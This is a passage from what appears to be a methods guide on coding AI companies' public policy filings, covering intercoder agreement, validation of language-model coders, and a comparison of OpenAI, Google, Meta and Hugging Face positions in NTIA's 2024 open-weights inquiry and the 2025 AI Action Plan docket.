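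Comparisons between dockets fail without this field because the requests asked about different things. NTIA asked which evaluations could reveal the risks of releasing weights, how developers could store weights securely, and whether rules should be voluntary or mandatory. A company that answered in full would have written pages about safety whatever its own priorities. NITRD described the 2025 Action Plan request as being about American dominance in AI and lighter burdens on companies.

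Suppose a company wrote ten paragraphs on safety in 2024, eight of them in answer to questions, and four in 2025, all unprompted. The total fell by 60%, but the number of unprompted paragraphs doubled from two to four. Neither change proves that the company's interest in safety shifted, because NTIA's questions in 2024 prompted most of the first total and left the company less to volunteer. The fairest comparison uses topics with the same prompt status in both dockets. For example, none of NTIA's questions mentioned incident reporting, so a researcher can compare a company's request for it in 2024 with an unprompted request in another docket.

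### Coding a passage from OpenAI's filing

The section of OpenAI's 2024 filing headed "Practices for developers of highly capable AI" begins with three paragraphs, about 320 words in all. The first balances people's freedom to take part in AI against the need to build and use highly capable systems safely. The second says that developers of models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create should assess them for catastrophic risk and, if the risk is high, take measures to reduce it before release. The third says that developers of cheaper models should not be expected to make these assessments.

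| Paragraph | Words | Coded by paragraph | Coded by recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom and safety | 82 | Safety content, no stance on testing | None |
| 2. Costly models | 112 | Pre-release testing: support | Pre-release testing: level unclear, on developers of costly models. Release safeguards: level unclear, on the same developers |
| 3. Cheaper models | 126 | Pre-release testing: oppose | Pre-release testing: nothing, on developers of cheaper models |

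Coding by paragraph classifies the whole passage as safety content, with one paragraph for testing and a slightly longer one against it. A researcher who added these up would report that OpenAI was divided on testing, or even leaned against it.

The three recommendations consistently call for testing the most expensive models and exempting the rest. But coding by recommendation leaves out the whole first paragraph and OpenAI's reasons for the exemption. OpenAI argued that testing costs at most a small fraction of a very large model's budget but could take up a substantial share of a small model's, which would discourage innovation and competition.

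One person assigned the codes in the table, and a second coder would be most likely to disagree about the level requested. OpenAI wrote that developers "should" assess their models, but did not say whether the law should require it. At the end of the filing, it praised the US AI Safety Institute's "voluntary" approach, so it probably meant a voluntary practice. But that sentence doesn't address who must test, so "unclear" is the safer code. Coding "should" as a call for a legal duty would record OpenAI as supporting mandatory testing based on one ambiguous word.

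Coders also need to read past the passage. In its second paragraph, OpenAI says that assessments make sense whether a company releases the weights or offers the model only through its own service. Two paragraphs after the passage, OpenAI also recommends that tests of an open-weight model cover the ways a malicious user could modify it. This recommendation applies only to developers who release their weights.

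NTIA asked about evaluations and about company frameworks for deciding when to release a model, so the recommendations on testing and safeguards count as "asked". NTIA also asked whether computing power was a useful threshold for managing risk, and OpenAI based its threshold on cost instead. The copy on OpenAI's website does not number its answers, so a coder has to match them to the questions by hand. OpenAI also suggested better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which none of NTIA's questions mentioned, so that suggestion counts as unprompted.

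### Common design errors

If two codes have overlapping definitions, the overlap can create an apparent finding. Carvão and colleagues included cybersecurity in their definitions of both safety and national security. The 20 documents they had chosen as model safety policies then averaged 54.7 out of 100 on national security and 53.3 on safety. Definitions that share content will produce similar scores even where the policies don't serve both purposes, although Carvão and colleagues regard the overlap as a real feature of AI policy, and protecting AI systems from attack does serve both. A recommendation can receive two codes, provided that different words in the text support each one.

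Giving each document a single label is worse. A coder who had to choose one stance on testing for OpenAI's whole filing would have to ignore either the request for tests or the exemption. *The People Have Spoken* gave most responses two labels from a set of six worldviews, such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate". Two labels are better than one, but they cannot show what a company requested on preemption or copyright.

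Some codes partly determine the findings. *The People Have Spoken* told its language model to classify responses that stressed American leadership in international competition as "National Security Hawk". It told the model not to classify them as "Responsible AI", even if they mentioned accountability, unless the focus was clearly on fairness or ethics. If the results showed little overlap between concern for American leadership and concern for accountability, this instruction would be part of the reason. The effect could be large in a docket where the government had asked how to keep America ahead.

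Combining codes into a total score can do the same thing less visibly. In the 2026 tool, testing requirements make up 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protection 10%. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are value judgements, but the experts they interviewed found them too abstract to criticise numerically. One expert also warned that a rubric with many items might encourage too much intervention. In a study of filings, a score like this could rank a company that made ten minor requests above one that asked for a single strict law. Reporting each code separately avoids this problem. It also helps to check that every code can record requests for stricter rules as easily as requests for weaker ones.

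## Applying the codes with people and language models

Different coders must be able to apply a finished codebook consistently. If two coders using the same rule label the same passage differently, an apparent difference between two companies may come from who coded which filing. Researchers therefore train coders and then test whether they agree.

### Training and testing coders

Training usually takes several rounds. In each, the coders label the same practice passages separately, compare their labels, discuss disagreements and add rules for difficult cases. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, describe three such rounds for a team of three learning to apply 72 codes to teachers' messages to an AI system. The team kept a record of borderline cases and turned it into a written protocol. Trade associations' filings make good practice material for a study of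 frontier developers because they cover the same subjects but are not among the filings the study will compare.

To test the codebook, each coder labels a fresh set of passages without talking to the others, and the researcher calculates agreement from those first labels. The coders can then settle their differences to produce a final version. Agreement calculated after that discussion would be close to perfect regardless of the codebook's quality.

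Coders often disagree because the codebook is unclear. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) themselves coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, without training or discussion. On one task, identifying references to an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was about 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement on the same texts rose to 0.64. Familiarity with the texts may have helped a little, but most of the recent language models they tested also improved, and those models kept no memory of the first round.

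### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of passages to which two coders give the same code. It can flatter them. If nearly every passage in a filing concerned safety, two people marking passages at random would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. The numerator is the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum they could have achieved beyond chance.

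Suppose two coders mark safety content as present or absent in 200 passages.

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Coder A: absent | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Coders A and B agree on 170 passages, or 85%. Each marks 80% of the passages as present, so by chance both would choose "present" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and "absent" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. The table also shows that coder B agreed on only 25 of the 40 passages that coder A marked as absent.

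Kappa depends heavily on how common a code is. The same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 if each coder marks half the passages as present, but only 0.17 if each marks 10%. With 200 passages, coders in the second case would each mark 20 and have only five in common. Nakamura and colleagues had this problem in four tasks where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85% in all four, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two coders, was below 0.45. Loss of control is likely to be a rare code in most company filings, so its raw agreement will look good almost regardless of how the coders apply it.

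Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but they use different scales. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives two. A kappa of 0.53 is "moderate" on one but too low for that label on the other, where "moderate" starts at 0.60. The evaluation also recommends reporting raw agreement beside kappa, partly because kappa assumes that coders guess when they are unsure, which professionals seldom do. For filings, it is best to report both figures for every code, along with the number of passages behind them. A single kappa for the whole codebook could be acceptable even if agreement on the code for loss of control was too low for the code to be of much use.

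### Language models as coders

A corpus of 35 filings is small enough for people to code in full. Language models become attractive when a study covers a whole docket, such as the 10,068 responses about the AI Action Plan. The researcher gives the model the codebook and one text at a time, and asks it to return the codes for that text in a fixed format.

Recent models apply codes about as well as careful people on many tasks. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the codebooks they had used themselves. On the seven tasks where the three human coders agreed best, agreement among the humans averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. On the seven harder tasks, agreement among the humans averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would have set a higher standard.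 Models have done worse on other kinds of text. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models looked for features such as synchronised singing and dancing. Their average kappa with one another was 0.23, compared with 0.57 for human coders.

The UK government has tested models on consultation responses, which are closer to company filings. The Department for Transport's tool uses Google's Gemini models to decide which themes each response mentions. When people and the tool coded the same responses separately, they agreed on 93% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71. In live use, reviewers saw the tool's labels and changed those they disagreed with, and agreement was 98%, with a kappa of 0.91. The gap could be due in part to the different sets of questions used in the two tests. It could also reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one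 has already seen, which the department lists as a risk of the second design.

The same problem affects *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which the Incubator for AI, another UK government team, tested its tool on responses to a consultation on disability benefits. The tool's labels were identical to a reviewer's for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical labels for only 65%. But every reviewer started from the tool's labels. If two reviewers each change a few different labels, each remains closer to the tool than to the other reviewer. The tool could therefore look more reliable than people even if reviewers had left many of its mistakes uncorrected. A fair test needs people to code the text before they see the model's answer.

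### Six worldviews in the Action Plan docket

*The People Have Spoken* is the largest published attempt to classify the Action Plan responses. For it, Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital, six from industry associations, and 14 from universities, advocacy groups, think tanks and companies outside technology. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify all 10,068 responses.

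Gemini assigned each respondent to an institution type and gave each response a primary and a secondary worldview from a list of six. Accelerationists want speed and little regulation. Responsible AI Advocates stress fairness, accountability and transparency. Open AI Innovators (a label unrelated to the company OpenAI) favour open models and shared data. Safety Advocates want to reduce catastrophic and long-term risks. Public Interest AI covers rights, consent and inclusion, and National Security Hawks treat AI as a strategic asset in competition between countries.

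Before the full run, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's classifications with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The classifications matched for about 99% of institution types and about 85% of worldviews. The researchers chose Gemini because it cost much less. They also added counterexamples and rules for overlapping categories to the prompt.

The final set held 16 responses from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society. Gemini discarded the remaining 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. "Civil Society" was a broad category that included private individuals, governments, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. Each response was supposed to get two worldview labels, but 463 from Civil Society had no valid second label, so the total was 18,703. Most of those 463 strongly opposed the way AI was developing, and some wanted development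 to stop. None of the six worldviews was designed for that position.

Carvão and colleagues concluded that technology companies broadly agreed on American leadership and light regulation but differed on much else. They contrasted established business technology suppliers, such as Microsoft and IBM, with frontier laboratories and internet platforms, which tended to be accelerationist. They found little advocacy for safety in the industry and named Anthropic as an exception. The table lists the worldviews under which they discussed each developer.

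| Developer | Worldviews | What the company wrote, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Accelerationist; National Security Hawk | Remove obstacles to energy projects; invest in AI for classified government systems |
| Anthropic | Safety Advocate; National Security Hawk | Require tests for critical security risks; tighten export controls |
| Google | Responsible AI Advocate; Accelerationist | Document models and match rules to risk; preempt state laws on frontier models |
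| Meta | Accelerationist; Open AI Innovator; National Security Hawk | Preempt state laws; support open models, which strengthen the US against China |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Advocate; National Security Hawk | Build trust so that people adopt AI; use US models in defence agencies |
| OpenAI | Accelerationist | Preempt state laws that would slow innovation |

These placements come from the paper's discussion of the filings and are not a list of Gemini's labels. Meta has three placements, although Gemini could give it at most two labels. The paper's charts show Gemini's labels only as totals for each type of institution. The labels for individual responses are in a separate data file.

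Google's placement varies even within the paper. It appears with the Responsible AI Advocates in one passage and as an accelerationist in another, and it is missing from the closing list of examples for each worldview. Both descriptions have some support, since Google asked for proportionate rules and preemption in the same filing.

### How far to trust the worldview labels

Carvão and colleagues published their full prompt, so readers can check the instructions for problems. One of several is that "containment" appears in the lists of typical phrases for two worldviews, Safety Advocate and National Security Hawk. A safety researcher might use the word to mean keeping an AI system under control, while a defence analyst might mean holding back a rival country.

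The instructions on American leadership also conflict. They treat "maintain global dominance" and "compete with China" as typical Accelerationist phrases, but the rule on American leadership assigns such language to National Security Hawk. A response could receive both labels, and two is the maximum, so a developer that wrote about China, deregulation and catastrophic risk could lose the safety label.

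The phrase "export controls" is also listed for National Security Hawk, whether the respondent supports or opposes them. Meta opposed export controls on open weights, while Anthropic wanted stricter controls. Gemini's prompt did include an instruction not to rely on key phrases alone and to consider why the respondent had used them, so only a comparison with human codes could show how many labels these flaws affected.

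The paper reports no such comparison. Carvão and colleagues say that they corrected "a few misclassifications" by hand, but both of their examples concern institution type. In one, Gemini had counted a Microsoft engineer's personal response as Big Tech. They had already read 45 responses closely. If two people had assigned two worldviews to each of those responses before seeing Gemini's answers, the paper could have reported an error rate, at least for organisations. The 45 included no private individuals, so estimating the error rate for them would have required a separate sample.

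Agreement between the two models cannot replace that benchmark, because a bad instruction could lead both to the same wrong label. The 99% figure for institution type is also less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt named all 16 Big Tech companies and most other respondents belonged to one very large category.

The 85% figure for worldviews is hard to interpret. The paper does not give the number of responses compared or the share that received each label, so readers cannot calculate kappa from it. It also does not say whether "agreement" means that both labels matched or at least one did. Two models that each picked two of the six labels at random would choose the same pair about 7% of the time and share at least one label 60% of the time. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, 85% agreement would be about 0.84 under the first definition and 0.63 under the second. Carvão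 and colleagues describe the comparison before they describe revising the prompt, so the figure may not apply to the final version.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. A current one would probably follow the prompt more faithfully, but that would not help where the prompt contradicts itself. The prompt also allowed Gemini to identify respondents from their file names, which creates another risk. A model that has learned from its training data that Anthropic is known for safety might rely on that reputation when a coding decision is close, just as a party's name influences some human coders.

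Human codes are an imperfect standard too. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the models' codes overlapped much less with the human coders' codes (an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the human coders' codes did with one another (0.52). Yet an education researcher who compared 855 pairs of code sets, without knowing who or what had produced them, showed no significant preference for the human coders' work over the models'. For several codes, the researcher rejected a reading that the human coders had agreed on. This was one person's judgement of teachers' messages, so it doesn't justify skipping human coding. But when a model and a person disagree about a filing, someone should reread the passage before counting the model as wrong.

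### Tying each code to a quotation

Rereading is much easier when every code comes with the words that led to it. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for responses to the European Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law. The software sends attached documents to a small OpenAI model one paragraph at a time, and sends short responses typed into the Commission's web form whole. The model must name the topics in the text and copy at least one exact quotation for each. It can choose from seven preset topics or propose a new one.

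The system produced 15,368 topic annotations and 20,951 supporting quotations from 4,322 responses. About 89% of the annotations used one of the fixed topics. The rest included subjects that the fixed list would have missed, such as age verification. But the model often gave one subject several names, so Bertaglia and colleagues had to reduce 1,458 new labels to 224.

*The People Have Spoken* also asked Gemini for a reason for each worldview, but the reason could be either a quotation or Gemini's own sentence, and one reason covered both labels. With the EU system, a reader can trace any topic to the words in the original response.

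Bertaglia and colleagues checked the quotations by searching for exact or near matches in the source paragraphs. They found 99.1% of the quotations, leaving roughly 190 unmatched. This is good evidence that the model rarely invented text, but it doesn't show that the quotations support the topics. A model could copy a sentence about data centres accurately and still label it "safety". Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of the topics to future work, so neither their study nor that of Carvão and colleagues has an error rate for its codes.

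Searching for quotations also cannot reveal what the model missed. The software scores each paragraph of an attached document and skips those with low scores, to keep page numbers and garbled text out of the model's input. Paragraphs score lower if they are short or contain many digits. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that this scoring works poorly on tables, lists of policy recommendations and brief formulaic statements. This matters little for their data, since about 94% of the responses were short texts typed into the web form. Company filings are usually long documents that put their requests in lists, so the same filter could remove the sentences a researcher most wants to code.

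### A procedure for checking a model's codes

The check starts with two trained coders, who should label a sample before they see any of the model's output, report their agreement, and then settle their differences. The researcher should write and adjust the prompt using other passages. Otherwise the prompt will fit the sample, and the measured error rate will be too low.

A random sample of 200 passages is enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points, but it is much less useful for rare codes. If 5% of passages mention loss of control, the sample will contain about ten of them, too few to show how many the model misses. The coders should therefore also read extra passages that the model marked as loss of control, and a larger random set of passages that it did not mark. In a study of only five companies, people should code everything. The model can serve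 as an additional coder, and people can reread the text where its codes differ from theirs.

Each code then needs two error rates: the share of the model's labels that are wrong and the share of genuine cases it missed. Overall scores hide large differences between codes. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested an earlier version of the Incubator for AI's tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool scored 0.76 out of 1 overall on a measure that combines both kinds of error, but on one question with ten themes, a single theme accounted for 84 of the 148 labels that reviewers removed. Across the consultation, the tool used "Other", the label for answers that fit no theme, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, but a model that uses "Other" this rarely would be unreliable for identifying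 new subjects a company had raised.

Researchers should also break down error rates by company. Suppose two developers each make 20 recommendations on safety, and the model finds 90% of them in one filing and 60% in the other because the second company calls the subject "security". The model would count 18 and 12, and the researcher would report a difference that does not exist.

A second model helps researchers decide which passages people should reread. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with one another far more on texts that also divided human coders, so passages on which two models differ are a good place to look for unclear rules. People should still check some passages on which the models agree, in case both made the same mistake. The choice of models also deserves some care, because GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini both come from companies with filings in the Action Plan docket.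 Nothing in the paper suggests that either model favoured its maker, but a researcher can easily test for this by removing or swapping the company names and running the passages again.

Some passages will remain ambiguous however good the rules are. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, which suits company filings. If a company makes 20 recommendations on safety measures, and it clearly asks for a binding duty in eight and says only that developers "should" do something in another four, then it asks for a binding duty in 40% to 60% of these recommendations.

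The researcher should publish the prompt, the model's exact version and settings, the date of the run, and the codes. Unlike a count of the word "safety", a model's codes may change from one run to the next. When Liu and colleagues ran four models twice under identical conditions, the least consistent model gave exactly the same set of codes both times for only 71% of messages.

Researchers should also fix the prompt before they see results for the companies, and disclose the versions they rejected. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published studies with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. A researcher free to choose among these combinations could produce a statistically significant difference between two groups of texts in 94% of cases where no real difference existed. Even honest researchers using the best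 models tested would reach wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. The tasks most prone to error included classifying ideology, which is similar to coding texts by the six worldviews. Newer models may do better, but readers can judge whether a finding depends on the choice of prompt only if researchers disclose the alternatives.

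## Comparing firms in the 2024 inquiry on open model weights

NTIA's 2024 inquiry is useful for comparing companies because they all received the same questions and deadline. Aaronson counts 52 questions, including sub-questions. NTIA asked what "open" means, how the risks and benefits of open weights compare with those of closed models, which tests and safeguards work, whether anyone can regain control of released weights, and what the government should do. NTIA proposed no rule, so companies had to set out their own positions.

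### Which companies filed

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) and the filings from Microsoft (2024) and OpenAI are all dated 27 March, the day of the deadline. No Anthropic filing has turned up in this docket. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) also went to NTIA, but it was for the previous year's inquiry into accountability, so it cannot be used as Anthropic's position on open weights.

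Hugging Face, which also filed, is a useful contrast because it runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and its business depends on developers publishing their weights.

The companies were responding to identical questions but did not all answer the same ones. Hugging Face skipped the question on legal and business issues. Meta went through the lettered sub-questions, but for more than a dozen of them it only referred to another answer. Google replied under the nine main questions and answered the two on risks and benefits together.

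Microsoft's position is the hardest to compare. According to the Open Source Initiative's short summary, Microsoft wanted policies that foster innovation and research and asked officials to consult open-source communities about the effects of any intervention. That is too little detail to code Microsoft's position on risk or testing, so the tables below cover the other four companies.

### How much of each filing concerned safety

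| Filing | Main text (words) | Safety content (words) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,200 | 1,500 | 65% |
| Google | 8,000 | 4,300 | 55% |
| Hugging Face | 6,500 | 2,600 | 40% |
| Meta | 12,500 | 4,000 | 30% |

These are rough estimates from a single reading, and they leave out footnotes, headings and restated questions. A paragraph counts as safety content if it is mainly about misuse, dangerous capabilities, testing, safeguards or the theft of weights. The OpenAI figures come from a word count and those for the three longer filings from line counts. A second coder could easily get a share ten percentage points higher or lower.

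Meta and Hugging Face both argued that openness improves security because outsiders can find and fix flaws. How to classify such passages matters more than the other decisions. The estimates count them as claims about the benefits of openness, and treating them as safety content instead would raise the safety share for both companies.

OpenAI devoted the largest share of its submission to safety but wrote the least about it, while Meta devoted the smallest share and wrote nearly three times as much about safety as OpenAI. Neither ranking shows which company cared most about safety, because nearly all of this content responded to NTIA's questions about risks, tests and safeguards. Much of Meta's safety content describes tests it already ran, and Meta also argued that it was too early to require specific tests.

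### The positions side by side

| Code | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk relative to closed models and existing tools | Users can remove safeguards, but this matters little for current models | Six added risks; the benefits of many open models are still greater | Closed models also leak; responsible openness is generally safer | Broadly similar to other software; depends on the use |
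| Can release be undone? | No | No | No reliable method against capable actors | Partly: platforms can remove models, but other copies may remain |
| When would restriction be justified? | When tests find high risk, until the developer reduces it | Strong presumption against releasing some future models | Developers should decide case by case; government should minimise limits | For specific harmful uses, with narrow rules |
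| Who should test? | Developers of the costliest models | Developers, with thresholds agreed with government | Developers, using common standards still to be written | Developers and independent outsiders |
| What should government do? | Convene experts, build test environments, keep the AI Safety Institute's approach voluntary | Help set risk thresholds, fund research, put liability close to the end user | Fund the AI Safety Institute, develop standards, avoid binding rules for now | Start with voluntary reporting, fund NIST, require transparency from commercial products |

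The first code concerns marginal risk, which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) defined in its filing as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or existing technologies such as search engines. The choice of comparison affects the answer. Meta gave the example of phishing emails, which criminals sent long before language models existed and which cause harm only when someone acts on them. Google agreed that NTIA should compare models with web search and reference books, but it found that open models carry added risks compared with closed ones, including that malicious users can retrain an open model and that its developer cannot apply fixes centrally.

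OpenAI gave the most concrete example of what a developer loses by releasing weights. It had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI couldn't see them. The example shows that closed access helps a developer catch misuse, but not how much damage the hackers could have done with the models. OpenAI wrote in the same filing that even its most capable models were not especially risky.

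Meta argued that secrecy offers little protection because weights can leak and open models are catching up with closed ones. Its evidence for the second point was weak. Meta noted that Llama 2, its main open model, beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, but GPT-3 dated from 2020 and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year before the deadline. Hugging Face made the same argument with a better-matched example, citing open models from 2022 that were comparable to GPT-3. OpenAI also expected the capabilities of frontier models to spread widely eventually. The companies therefore disagreed less about whether dangerous capabilities would spread than about whether delaying their spread was worthwhile. OpenAI wanted to use the delay to strengthen defences, for example by warning operators of critical infrastructure before a wide release.

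NTIA asked whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public. Meta replied that determined and well-resourced actors could overcome every method it knew of. This is good evidence because Meta had the most to lose from saying so, and Google and OpenAI said much the same. Hugging Face was more optimistic, but it was answering a slightly different question. It had limited the use of GPT-4chan, a model prone to producing harassing text, on its own platform. Such limits make a model harder to find but do not delete copies that people have already downloaded, and Hugging Face acknowledged that models shared directly between users are harder to withdraw.

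The companies drew different conclusions from this. Google held its open Gemma models to a higher standard than its closed ones and tested them by retraining them to behave as badly as possible. Meta also relied on checks before release but expected outside developers to help find problems afterwards. It had withheld some models, including Audiobox, which generates audio and could be used to imitate people's voices.

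Google went furthest toward supporting restrictions on open release. It described a class of future models that developers should presumably not release openly because of skills such as deception, cyberattack or self-replication. It also suggested that, before releasing their most capable models openly, developers could have to offer them through a controlled service for an extended period without a major safety incident. But in a footnote, it urged the Commerce Department to be cautious about imposing restrictions until definitions were more precise. A coder who read only the executive summary would miss that footnote and could make Google look more ready for legal limits than it was.

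When NTIA asked which risks were the most severe, Meta answered that the worst would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries invested in them. It opposed binding rules on the technology "at this time" but supported federal legislation to create common standards and avoid a patchwork of state laws. Those positions are compatible, but a single code for "supports legislation" would omit Meta's opposition to binding rules.

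The proposals on testing also differ in who would check the results. OpenAI's exemption for cheaper models would leave many open developers untested for catastrophic risk. Google didn't want companies to set thresholds alone, and wanted government to take a leading role on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Hugging Face argued that developers have reasons to play down their products' flaws, so outsiders need enough access to run their own tests. It was also more worried than the others about present harms. It named fake intimate images made without consent as the most serious and pressing risk, and said the most concerning models were far smaller than those the government was asking about.

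None of the four asked NTIA for an immediate ban on releasing weights. They disagreed mainly about future models and who would decide when a model had become too dangerous to release.

### Does business model predict position?

One simple explanation for the differences is that companies defend what they sell. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a version of this argument in the same docket. According to the Open Source Initiative, the firm told NTIA to be wary of claims about the risks of open models, especially claims from AI companies seeking protection from competition.

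If that is right, OpenAI should have been the most restrictive, because it sold access to closed models. Meta and Hugging Face should have been the most favourable to open weights. Google sold access to its closed Gemini models and gave away the weights of Gemma, so it should have been in between.

Meta and Hugging Face fit the prediction well. OpenAI fits only in part. It stressed the advantages of closed access, but it also wrote that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open and closed releases, and it never proposed a presumption against open weights. Google did propose one, although it released weights itself, so the order of the two companies is the reverse of the predicted order.

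Microsoft is a poor test of whether firms' positions follow their commercial interests, because nearly any position would have suited some part of the company. It had invested heavily in OpenAI and sold access to OpenAI's models, but it also owns GitHub, and its cloud service offered Llama 2. The summary of its filing is favorable to open source.

Business interests may explain the details of the firms' submissions better than their overall positions. NTIA explained that the executive order behind the inquiry defined the models in question as having at least tens of billions of parameters. Google's two Gemma models had 2 billion and 7 billion, while the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion. A restriction based on that definition would have affected Meta's best-known open model but neither Gemma model. Hugging Face similarly wanted extra scrutiny for models that run at large scale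 on cloud computers. That scrutiny would fall mostly on companies that sell access to their own models.

OpenAI's testing proposal doesn't fit the theory easily, since it would have applied to OpenAI itself. The theory could still explain the proposal if OpenAI already ran such tests, because the requirement would then add little work for OpenAI and might burden its rivals. But a theory that can explain both a request that spares a company and one that burdens it is hard to prove wrong.

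With so few companies, even a perfect match between business model and policy requests would be weak evidence. If two of five companies sold closed models, three released weights, and business model had no effect on what they asked for, the two closed companies would still be the two most restrictive one time in ten. With three companies of each kind, a perfect split would happen one time in twenty. The real sample is smaller, since only four filings have detailed codes. Two of the six companies also have mixed businesses, which an analyst could classify either way after seeing the results.

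A firm's beliefs about risk could also shape its business model. OpenAI said it sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it because the revenue would pay for its research and because it could respond to misuse more easily. If the concern about misuse was sincere, it helped to shape the business model. We can't tell from the filings in which direction the influence ran.

A better test would use all 30 firms that Aaronson found in the docket. Researchers would classify each firm's business before reading its filing, and coders would not see company names. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, is one likely addition to the open side. According to the Open Source Initiative, Databricks wanted open weights allowed even for frontier models.

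Several companies have changed their practices since the inquiry, so a second test could follow the same firm over time. OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. A month earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Google has released more Gemma models, and Microsoft has released more versions of Phi, its family of small open models. Anthropic has kept its Claude models closed, but eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports that the company does not want a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point about irreversibility that Google and Meta had made in 2024.

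### How NTIA used the responses

Firms submitted only 30 of the 326 distinct responses that Aaronson counted. Individuals submitted 241, about a third of them anonymously. Most respondents concentrated on one or two questions, and Databricks was one of the few to answer every question. The long filings from Google, Meta and Hugging Face therefore covered an unusually large share of the inquiry.

Aaronson found that NTIA's final report barely referred to the responses and gave no details of what the public had said. She tried to ask the agency why, but it cancelled the interview. She also found little sign that NTIA had tried to reach a broad range of people. Its head, Alan Davidson, announced the inquiry at an event in December 2023 and promoted it in a speech six days before the deadline, but the other speeches she found came after it.

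Her study focused more on the consultation process than on the arguments in the filings. She sorted respondents by type and compared NTIA's conduct with a standard scale of public participation, which runs from informing people to giving them the final decision. She quoted a few filings but did not code what each respondent wanted. Her evidence supports a criticism of how NTIA reported the consultation, but it cannot show whether the filings influenced the agency's advice.

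NTIA's July 2024 advice to monitor open weights without restricting them was compatible with what all four companies had requested, but it would be a mistake to credit their filings for it. The only acknowledgement of feedback that Aaronson found was in Davidson's speech of 21 March, six days before the date on the filings from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Davidson said NTIA had already learned the importance of marginal risk and of treating openness as a matter of degree.

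## Comparing firms in the 2025 AI Action Plan request

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked what its AI Action Plan should contain. This open question covered all of AI policy, whereas NTIA had asked companies 52 questions about one subject in 2024. Companies had to choose their own subjects in 2025, so these filings are better evidence of what they wanted most, although they were writing for an administration that had made its preferences clear.

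### The request and its framing

President Trump ordered the plan three days after taking office. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 6 February, and responses were due by 15 March. Officials asked for the "highest priority policy actions" that would strengthen American dominance in AI. They also wrote that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked, had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate".

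Officials suggested about 20 topics, including chips, energy, open source development, intellectual property, procurement and export controls. The list also included "risks, regulation and governance" and "technical and safety standards", so a company could discuss the dangers of AI within the suggested topics. Asking for a new legal duty was harder, because officials had just described Biden's requirements as a burden. In February, Vice President JD Vance had also told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

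No topic in this docket counts as "asked", because the request contained no specific questions. Most of the topics compared below were "listed", but state preemption and liability were not, so companies that raised them did so unprompted. The request's phrase "regulation and governance" is too broad to count as a question about whether federal law should override state law, though a lenient coder could fit both topics under it.

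The companies borrowed the administration's language. OpenAI and Google both quoted Vance's Paris speech on their first pages, and Anthropic endorsed America's "dominance and leadership" (p. 1). Coders should treat these phrases as courtesies and code only the requests that follow.

The notice limited each response to 15 pages, whereas Meta's 2024 filing on open weights ran to at least 47. OpenAI used all 15, so writing more on one subject meant writing less on another. Lack of space cannot explain what Google and Anthropic left out, since Google used 12 pages and Anthropic 10.

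### What each company put first

The table lists the main subjects of three filings in the order each company presented them. Anthropic (2025) dated its filing 6 March. OpenAI's, signed by Lehane (2025), and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) are dated 13 March.

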